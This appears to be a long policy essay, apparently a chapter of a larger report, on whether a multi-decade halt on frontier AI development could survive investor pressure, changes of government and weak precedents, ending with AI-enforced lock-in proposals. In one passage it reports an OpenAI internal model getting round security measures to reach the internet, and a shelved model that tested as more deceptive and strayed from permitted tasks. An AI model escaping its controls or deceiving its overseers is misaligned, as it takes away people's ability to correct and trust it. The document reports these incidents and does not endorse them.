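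## Can a company keep to a halt against its investors and competitors?

A halt can also end openly, when the company that began it decides to resume. A company that stops training new models still has customers, suppliers, staff and shareholders, who can all push it to start again.

### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic is the clearest example, because it had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before listing on the stock market. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. That revenue could also fall quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of it comes from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts guaranteed only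 about $10.8 billion of future sales, less than three months' revenue at the time.

An AI company keeps its customers while its models are good. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. A company that released no new models would probably do worse.

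The company's customers can leave, but it can't easily get out of its contracts with suppliers. Anthropic has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing power, by Tully's count, and must pay about 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether it uses the capacity or not. The company told investors that to meet such commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." OpenAI has promised about $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

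AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares. 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, reports that OpenAI's share-based pay came to more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, over twice as much as a year before. If a halt lowers the share price, employees lose money, and rivals can offer them both higher pay and the work they were trained to do.

The law puts only limited pressure on a company to end a halt. Directors of an ordinary American company must serve its shareholders' interests, but courts rarely second-guess business decisions made honestly and with proper information. A board could easily defend a delay of some months as protecting the company's long-term value, but it would have more trouble defending a twenty-year halt, which would give up most of the business that shareholders paid for.

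### What a one-year halt would cost

Suppose Anthropic trains no new models for a year but keeps selling the ones it has, while its rivals carry on. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Its running costs, excluding share-based pay, are therefore about $60 billion a year. The company had just grown 45% in three months, so it is a cautious guess that revenue would have doubled without the halt. If revenue stayed flat instead, the halt would cost Anthropic $67 billion in sales.

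The effect on Anthropic's cash depends on its computing contracts. The $441 billion comes to $63 billion a year if it is spread evenly over seven years, which is only an assumption. Anthropic spent on computing at a rate of about $24 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so its costs would rise by roughly $40 billion a year.

| Anthropic during a one-year halt | Revenue | Costs | Change in cash |
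|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay, computing bill stays the same | $67 billion | $60 billion | +$7 billion |
| Customers stay, computing bill rises | $67 billion | $100 billion | −$33 billion |
| Half the revenue disappears over the year, computing bill rises | $50 billion | $100 billion | −$50 billion |

Anthropic can afford any of these. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and netted about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale. In the table's worst case, the money would last almost four years if revenue then stayed at half its old level.

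Shareholders would lose far more from a halt than the company would. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the stock market valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. That is 26 times its yearly revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue grows a great deal. If investors stopped expecting growth and paid ten times revenue, the company's market value would fall by more than $1 trillion.

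OpenAI is in a weaker position. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, out of reserves of about $130 billion. It had no debt in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), so the computing contracts are its main obligation. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts $105 billion in revenue, and earlier this year it forecast that it would use up $57 billion in cash. If revenue stayed at $50 billion instead, the shortfall would add to the cash used, and the reserves would run out after 14 to 20 months. The longer time assumes that OpenAI saves the cost of serving the customers it fails to win.

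### What happened when companies tried to hold back

OpenAI's board dispute of November 2023 tested whether a board can overrule everyone with money at stake, although it was not about a halt. The board governed a non-profit whose duty was to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, when many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Even so, the directors had full legal authority but could not use it once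 the staff and the main investor opposed them.

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted longer, for 29 months. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

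Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises to do more if it can be confident that its competitors will too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

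Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The company's argument about lone pauses is sound but limited. A rival soon closes a lead of a few months, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. By 2026 a pause had become more likely and much more expensive, and those are the conditions in which such a promise is supposed to matter. If such promises last 29 months on average, the hazard rate is about 41% a year, and fewer than one in a thousand would survive for twenty years.

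In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

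OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The safety test served its purpose, since OpenAI never released the model that failed it, but customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new model.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can force

Anthropic tried to protect itself from this pressure before it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

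| Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|
| The public | One vote per share, but always fewer votes in total than the founders |
| Business partners | Almost none |
| A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Other employees | Votes on a few specified matters |

The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their shares carry no right to profits. Public shareholders cannot replace most of the board, outvote the founders, or order Anthropic to resume training. They knew this when they bought, and still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that the company had first suggested (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

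Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who halted development for that purpose would be on firmer legal ground than those of an ordinary company, though the legal form doesn't require them to halt. Members of the public would bear most of the risk, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and those of a listed company need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

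Investors can still sell their shares. A falling share price reduces what employees earn and makes it harder to raise more money, which matters to a company with Anthropic's commitments. Some suppliers also have influence as lenders or shareholders. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google, another supplier, bought $10 billion worth and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more if certain conditions are met.

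The weakest point is that the Trust can be overruled. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees do this together, and he expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. He also sees the Trust as a body for good governance, not specifically for AI safety. These arrangements protect a halt well while the founders want it, but if they wanted to end it, the trustees could only object, and the final decision would lie with people who own a great many shares.

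The founders' stated plans do not suggest that they would halt alone. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, and it would not slow frontier AI development by itself. However, the company delayed one training run a month later, which is more than it had promised in the filing.

### People who leave and money spent on politics

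A company's restraint depends partly on a few people who may not stay. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, ten months into a four-year programme, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani.

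On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it calls a breach of trust, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests first. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He says talking to METR was part of the job.

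Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. But the three also fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and the dismissals could have had that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate. That would matter for a halt, because inspectors rely on insiders to report violations.

Staff departures could also strengthen a halt. The researchers who most want to build stronger models would probably leave a company that had stopped, and those who stayed would be more willing to wait. But the researchers who left would then be speeding up the company's rivals.

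Companies can also try to stop governments from restraining them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans and a means of shutting the models down. The governor vetoed it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped back a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

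These sums are small compared with what a halt would cost. If a halt took $1 trillion off one company's value, shareholders would, on average, recover the cost of a $1 billion campaign that raised the chance of preventing the halt by a tenth of a percentage point. Barnett thinks that AI companies' political influence makes governments more likely to refuse international inspections, and that this influence grows as society comes to depend on AI.

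### Evidence that companies can afford caution

Anthropic has accepted serious losses before. It refused to allow the American government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could include domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the courts have so far disagreed about whether the Pentagon's decision was lawful. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly, but it had given up only one large customer, and a halt would risk losing all of them.

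Caution can also help a company hire. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after hearing that they had lost candidates over them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for its recent delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is only weak evidence about how investors would react to a year-long halt, because share prices move for many reasons and a six-week delay is a small part of a company's future.

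Moving too fast can also cost a company money. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis 14 months later, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. An AI company could do far more damage. Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A company that fears such an accident has a commercial reason to delay a faulty model, but only until it fixes the fault.

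### Would a law remove the pressure?

The companies themselves are now asking for binding limits. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Altman and Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Asking for a law in general terms is easy, and some of the companies that said they wanted regulation in 2023 opposed SB 1047 a year later. Their support will be more convincing if it continues once legislators draft a bill that would stop one of their training runs.

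A law that stopped every company would remove almost all of the pressure that comes from losing customers to better new models. The first two rows of the table would then be more likely than the third. Existing models can also be very profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on the computing power that served its customers, and four times as much on computing for research. Companies that no longer had to pay for that research might come to like a law that kept anyone from overtaking them. But their profits would shrink as competitors with cheaper models reached the permitted level. If the law covered only American companies, foreign ones could go past that level, and the argument that a halt lets competitors get ahead would apply to China instead of OpenAI.

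If the law required a halt, shareholders would lose the growth they expected and suppliers would lose orders. Anthropic and OpenAI together have promised to spend well over $1 trillion on computing. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12% in a day on news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Chipmakers, cloud companies and their investors would all have reason to lobby for repeal, which would shift much of the pressure from company boards to legislators.

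Legislators are better placed than AI companies to resist lobbying against a halt. They don't go bankrupt when AI revenue falls, and no single company can repeal a law the way Anthropic rewrote its own policy. The lobbying would probably be strongest in the first years, while the companies still had to pay for data centres they could not fully use. OpenAI's commitments run to 2030. Once such contracts expire and investors have accepted their losses, fewer people would gain from ending the halt. A government that wanted its law to last could pay part of the cost of cancelling the contracts, or let the companies use the chips to run existing models.

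## Do halts survive changes of government?

A law or treaty restrains companies only while governments keep it, and most leaders who approve a halt will have left office long before it is 20 or 30 years old. Carlsmith expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain, partly because new leaders may take their countries out of it.

### How many leaders a long halt must outlast

If the United States and China began a halt in January 2027, the United States would inaugurate a president five times in the following 20 years and seven times in 30, though some of these would be for second terms. Since 1953, a new president has taken office every five and a half years on average, and the presidency has changed parties about every seven. A 20-year halt would therefore probably have to survive about four new presidents, and a 30-year halt five or six.

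China has had no fixed timetable for changing leaders since it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018. Xi Jinping, who has led the country since 2012, would be 93 at the end of a 20-year halt. China would almost certainly change leaders at least once in that time, and probably twice during a 30-year halt. Together, the United States and China would have about five changes of leader in 20 years and seven or eight in 30.

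If each new leader has a chance r of ending the halt, it survives n changes with probability (1 − r)^n.

| Chance that each new leader ends the halt | Survives five changes (about 20 years) | Survives eight changes (about 30 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 66% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% |
| 15% | 44% | 27% |
| 25% | 24% | 10% |

If each change of government has a 15% chance of ending a halt, turnover alone is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 4% a year. That is above the 3.5% total that gives a halt an even chance of lasting 20 years. For an 80% chance of surviving five changes, the risk at each one could be no higher than 4.4%.

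A halt is probably most fragile at the first handover to a rival party, when voters still associate it with the people who began it. If the risk that it ends is 30% at the first handover and halves at each later one, the halt has a 52% chance of surviving all five, but a halt that has survived the first two has an 87% chance of surviving the other three. Advocates therefore have good reason to want both American parties behind a halt from the start, even if that means weaker terms.

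### Reversals in American AI policy

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it in a single line among the 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled that day, many of which concerned climate, immigration or diversity. A halt that voters see as one party's project could be revoked in the same way, without much debate about AI.

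The next administration dropped Biden's licensing system for AI chips two days before companies had to start complying, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

Trump's own policy has also changed. In June 2026 he issued an executive order on AI, supported by a voluntary framework for government review of frontier systems. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking him to publish the framework.

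On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page document as formalising industry self-regulation.

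In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord does not stop any training. On the day he signed it, Trump said he would never "stifle" the technology. The American and Chinese governments had agreed a week earlier on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because America was leading. A halt enforced by America requires a president who sees that lead as a reason to impose one.

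Trump's successor could drop the accord without signing anything, or go much further. In August 2026 likely Democratic candidates for 2028 avoided backing Senator Bernie Sanders's push to pause AI (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). A month later, after a series of hacks by AI agents, several were competing to show they took the danger seriously. Senator Jon Ossoff called for inspectors in AI laboratories and an AI treaty, while Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). By December the front-runners had taken clearly different positions on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). If the next president starts a halt as one party's policy, a successor who opposes it could take office as early as 2033.

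### How earlier halts ended

Governments and scientists have stopped or limited several other technologies, for periods of seven months to more than half a century. For treaties, the period starts when the treaty took effect.

| Halt or agreement | Start | End | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb |
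| Nuclear test moratorium (United States, Britain, Soviet Union) | November 1958 | September 1961 | 2 years 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| American funding pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years 2 months | The government replaced it with case-by-case review |
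| Iran nuclear deal | July 2015 | May 2018 | 2 years 10 months | The United States withdrew |
| New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15 years | It expired without a replacement |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences | October 1972 | June 2002 | Nearly 30 years | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles | June 1988 | August 2019 | 31 years | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violations |
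| Antarctic mining ban | January 1998 | Still in force | Nearly 29 years so far | – |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | March 1970 | Still in force | 56 years so far | – |
| Restraint on human germline editing | 1990s, with no single date | Mostly holding | About 30 years so far | – |

The American nuclear monopoly put the United States in a position to seek a halt, though it was not itself a halt. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in August 1949, nearly four years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely.

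The table allows a rough check on the 15% used in the example. Six of its entries are international agreements that passed from one American president to another: the ABM and INF treaties, New START, the Iran deal, the NPT and the Antarctic ban. Together they went through 30 changes of president, counting each agreement separately. In four of those changes, or about 13%, the new president ended the agreement or let it lapse. That is close to 15%, but Trump was the new president in three of the four, so the figure depends heavily on one person.

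Keeping the same leader doesn't guarantee that a halt will last either. Nikita Khrushchev began the Soviet nuclear test moratorium and later broke it, and two months after that the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever built. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, after more than two decades in power.

New START ended because the United States and Russia could not agree on what should follow it. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021. Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow offered to keep the main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides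 talked. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations should already have begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

### Why some lasted longer than others

A ban is easiest to keep when few people want what it forbids. Antarctica, where mining is banned, may have valuable minerals, but nobody has shown that extracting them would be profitable. Missile defence worked poorly in 1972, so neither superpower gave up much by limiting it in the ABM Treaty. By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and he withdrew the United States from the treaty.

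AI has far more military and commercial value than most of the technologies in the table. Aaron Scher of MIRI points out in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that it also belongs mainly to private companies, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. A market's size can't be compared directly with a company's share value, but Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times as large as the CFC industry was.

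The CFC agreement is still in force, partly because manufacturers soon had other chemicals to sell. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. It has lasted more than 60 years, partly because they also had a substitute in underground testing.

Under a halt on AI, the substitutes would be existing models and narrow systems for particular jobs. Carlsmith thinks such systems could in principle deliver many of the same benefits, but he expects people to give up more than supporters of this approach hope. Existing models may satisfy most customers in the first years of a halt but seem much less adequate after fifteen years.

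Good inspections also help a halt last, though less than one might expect. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Inspections guard against cheating, but they don't stop a leader who thinks the halt is a bad deal from abandoning it. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that even enemies can agree to inspections, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. A halt on AI would be partly verifiable, because inspectors can check large data centres but will find it harder to detect better algorithms or small clusters.

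Legal form seems to make a large difference. An American administration could undo Biden's executive order, the gain-of-function pause and the Iran deal without Congress, and none of them lasted much more than three years. The treaties that the Senate approved lasted at least 15 years. This may be partly because approval takes two-thirds of the Senate, which usually requires support from both parties. A president can still leave a treaty that the Senate has approved, as Bush did when he gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress.

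A treaty backed by an American law would be stronger, because a president who withdrew from the treaty would still need Congress to repeal the law. In China, the party leadership could reverse course whatever legal form a halt took, so its survival would depend more on whether successive leaders thought it served the country.

Exit clauses matter less than they seem to. Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The Antarctic mining ban is harder to escape, because until 2048 the countries that manage the continent can lift it only if they all agree.

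A fixed end date is probably more dangerous than an exit clause, because the agreement expires unless the leaders in office on that date renew it. NPT members faced such a date in 1995 and made the treaty permanent, but New START's two members failed to replace their treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement, which carries the same risk even if it makes the agreement easier to sign. The drafters of a halt can choose its legal form and exit terms, but they have little influence over how much governments want stronger AI.

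A moral taboo can protect a halt when the law is patchy. Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, and many countries forbid using it to produce children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The halt survived, though several start-ups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop the technology.

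No comparable taboo exists against building more capable AI. Scher notes that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous, as they do nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A taboo might develop, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. But this would restrain a new president only if they believed it, and Trump's response to the warnings suggests that not every president will.

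### Why the record may be too encouraging

The table contains famous cases, which tend to be agreements that governments actually reached. It leaves out halts that never began, such as the international control of nuclear work that the United States proposed in 1946. The longest-lasting cases may have lasted because few governments seriously wanted to end them. However, three of them are still going, so their final lengths will be greater than the table shows.

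A more serious problem with these precedents is that most of the agreements could survive being broken. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect, the first three while outside the treaty, although South Africa later dismantled its own. The treaty is still useful because each new nuclear power makes the world more dangerous without ending it. But if one secret or defiant project builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, every other country's compliance won't help.

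By that stricter standard, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons lasted only four years after the NPT took effect, until India's test in May 1974. The restraint on germline editing lasted about two decades. Of the long-lived cases in the table, only the Antarctic mining ban has no known major breach, and the activity it forbids is also the least profitable.

### Will the public keep supporting a halt?

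Public opinion could keep a halt in place through several changes of government, because candidates rarely promise to end a popular rule. A 2026 poll in the same series as Stokel-Walker's article found that American voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In July 2023, a YouGov poll had already found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

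This support may be weaker than it looks, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. Some of it comes from worries that have little to do with superintelligence. Rugaber and colleagues describe opposition to data centres among supporters of both parties over local problems such as energy costs. If a halt ended the data centre construction boom, it would remove one of people's reasons for supporting the halt.

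Dependence on AI, by contrast, makes a halt harder to sustain. Barnett expects restraint to have more visible drawbacks as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. People may value AI that does dangerous work, contributes to medicine or keeps them company, and companies may promise greater benefits from models they have not yet built. Job losses and criminal misuse might offset some of this support.

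Barnett would therefore let people keep using existing systems during a halt. This should help the halt last a great deal longer, since most people would lose nothing they already had. Voters who rely on AI services could even become more cautious, if they came to fear that a faulty new model might disrupt them. But an army that depends on AI has a lasting reason to want better AI than its rival's, and its generals may argue for developing it to every new leader.

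Support for a halt may also weaken as the benefits of stronger AI become clearer. In the first years, nobody can point to a patient who died because of the halt. After a decade, scientists might have good evidence that a slightly more capable model would find a treatment for a common disease. Patients and their families would then have a concrete reason to oppose the halt, while its supporters would still be warning of a disaster that had not happened.

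If a halt works, the danger may come to seem remote. Fear of recombinant DNA faded within a few years as scientists did the experiments and nothing went badly wrong. American authorities began relaxing their rules in the late 1970s. A halt on AI would produce less evidence of this kind, because nobody would be building the systems that people feared. Voters would have to rely on experts and memories of earlier incidents to judge the danger.

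Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how quickly an accident can change a government's policy. A centre-left government passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's coalition extended the life of the reactors in 2010, but restored the phase-out within months of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

Italy's halt on nuclear power has lasted even longer. Voters turned against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94% of voters in a 2011 referendum rejected the idea. Italy has gone without nuclear power under more than twenty governments, although in 2025 the government approved a draft law to revive it. Both countries could buy electricity from their neighbours, and neither feared that a rival's reactors would give the rival a military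 advantage. A frightening but limited AI accident might affect voters as Chernobyl did, but a government cannot plan a halt around one.

Support for a long halt may also depend on whether alignment research is making progress. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith weighs how much each further year of delay reduces the risk from AI against the risks people face while they wait. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate these risks, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The threshold is lower the more weight one gives to future generations.

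Carlsmith thinks a halt could easily survive changes of government for some years, but perhaps not for decades. A president who took office in the fifteenth year of a halt and learned that alignment research had stalled would have a respectable argument for ending the halt, even if every country had kept its promises.

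## Could advanced AI make a halt permanent?

Many halts would end because of the people who enforce them. Officials retire, new presidents disagree with old ones, and there are too few inspectors to check everything. A leading actor with sufficiently capable AI might hand much of the enforcement to AI systems. Some researchers think an institution staffed this way could keep a policy in force longer than any human government has lasted.

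### The lock-in argument

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest version of this idea. It argues that an institution made up of artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people can, could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper claims that this would be technically possible, not that it will happen.

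The argument that advanced AI could make a halt permanent starts with digital storage. Human institutions drift from their founders' intentions because the founders die and later generations read the founding documents differently, but a digital file can stay exactly the same. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a file, and each has a 1% chance of being damaged between checks. If the institution always restores the version that most copies agree on, it will restore a damaged version at most about once in 100,000 checks, and extra copies make errors rarer. The file could be a complete AI system that understands what the founders wanted. Centuries later, the institution could restart it and ask how a rule applies to a case nobody foresaw.

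AI systems would also do the institution's work, including policing and defence, so it would not have to keep recruiting people who agree with its goals. AI systems do not age, and if one starts to behave differently, the institution can replace it with a fresh copy of the original. Copies can check one another's decisions, but they would miss a fault they all share, so the original has to behave as intended.

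The remaining threats come from outside the institution. Backups stored in many places protect against natural disasters, and an institution far stronger than everyone else can defeat a rebellion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would be enough if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself.

An AI enforcer could remove the risk that a new leader ends the halt, which is about 4% a year if each new leader has a 15% chance of ending it. But this works only if new leaders cannot switch the enforcer off. A president who can do so threatens the halt as much as one who can cancel a treaty. Today's leaders would therefore have to deny all their successors the power to end the halt.

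The argument also assumes that researchers have built AGI and know how to give it goals that it will keep. Giving AGI lasting goals is a large part of the alignment problem, and most advocates of a halt want it so that researchers have time to solve that problem. The assumption is not quite circular, because human-level AI may be much easier to align than superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his own case for thinking this century unusually important (Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*), because he had only a sketchy account of it and some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided much of the missing detail, but nobody has yet built anything like the institution it describes.

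### Earlier plans for a single enforcer

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a world democracy or dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. Any of these could end arms races, because no independent rivals would be left. Bostrom thought humanity would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might last forever if its security technology could suppress every internal challenge.

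Bostrom's later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to want such powers. According to the hypothesis, there is some level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom argues that humanity stays vulnerable until governments have done both. In his most extreme illustration, as Futurism describes it, people wear tags that send data to monitoring stations, and AI systems watch the data and alert human officers to signs of danger. Bostrom told an audience that mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", but that in an unlucky world they might be the only way to survive. AI would put the world in that position once a single ordinary chip could train a dangerous system, which takes about ten years in the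 standard example if g is 3.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI that would enforce the halt itself. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and refrain from rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. He accepts that installing it would take either one party acting without everyone else's permission or much closer cooperation between governments than exists today. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny that holds back superintelligence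 forever. For a halt to have at least an even chance of lasting 200 years, the total hazard can be no more than about 0.35% a year, a tenth of the limit for a 20-year halt.

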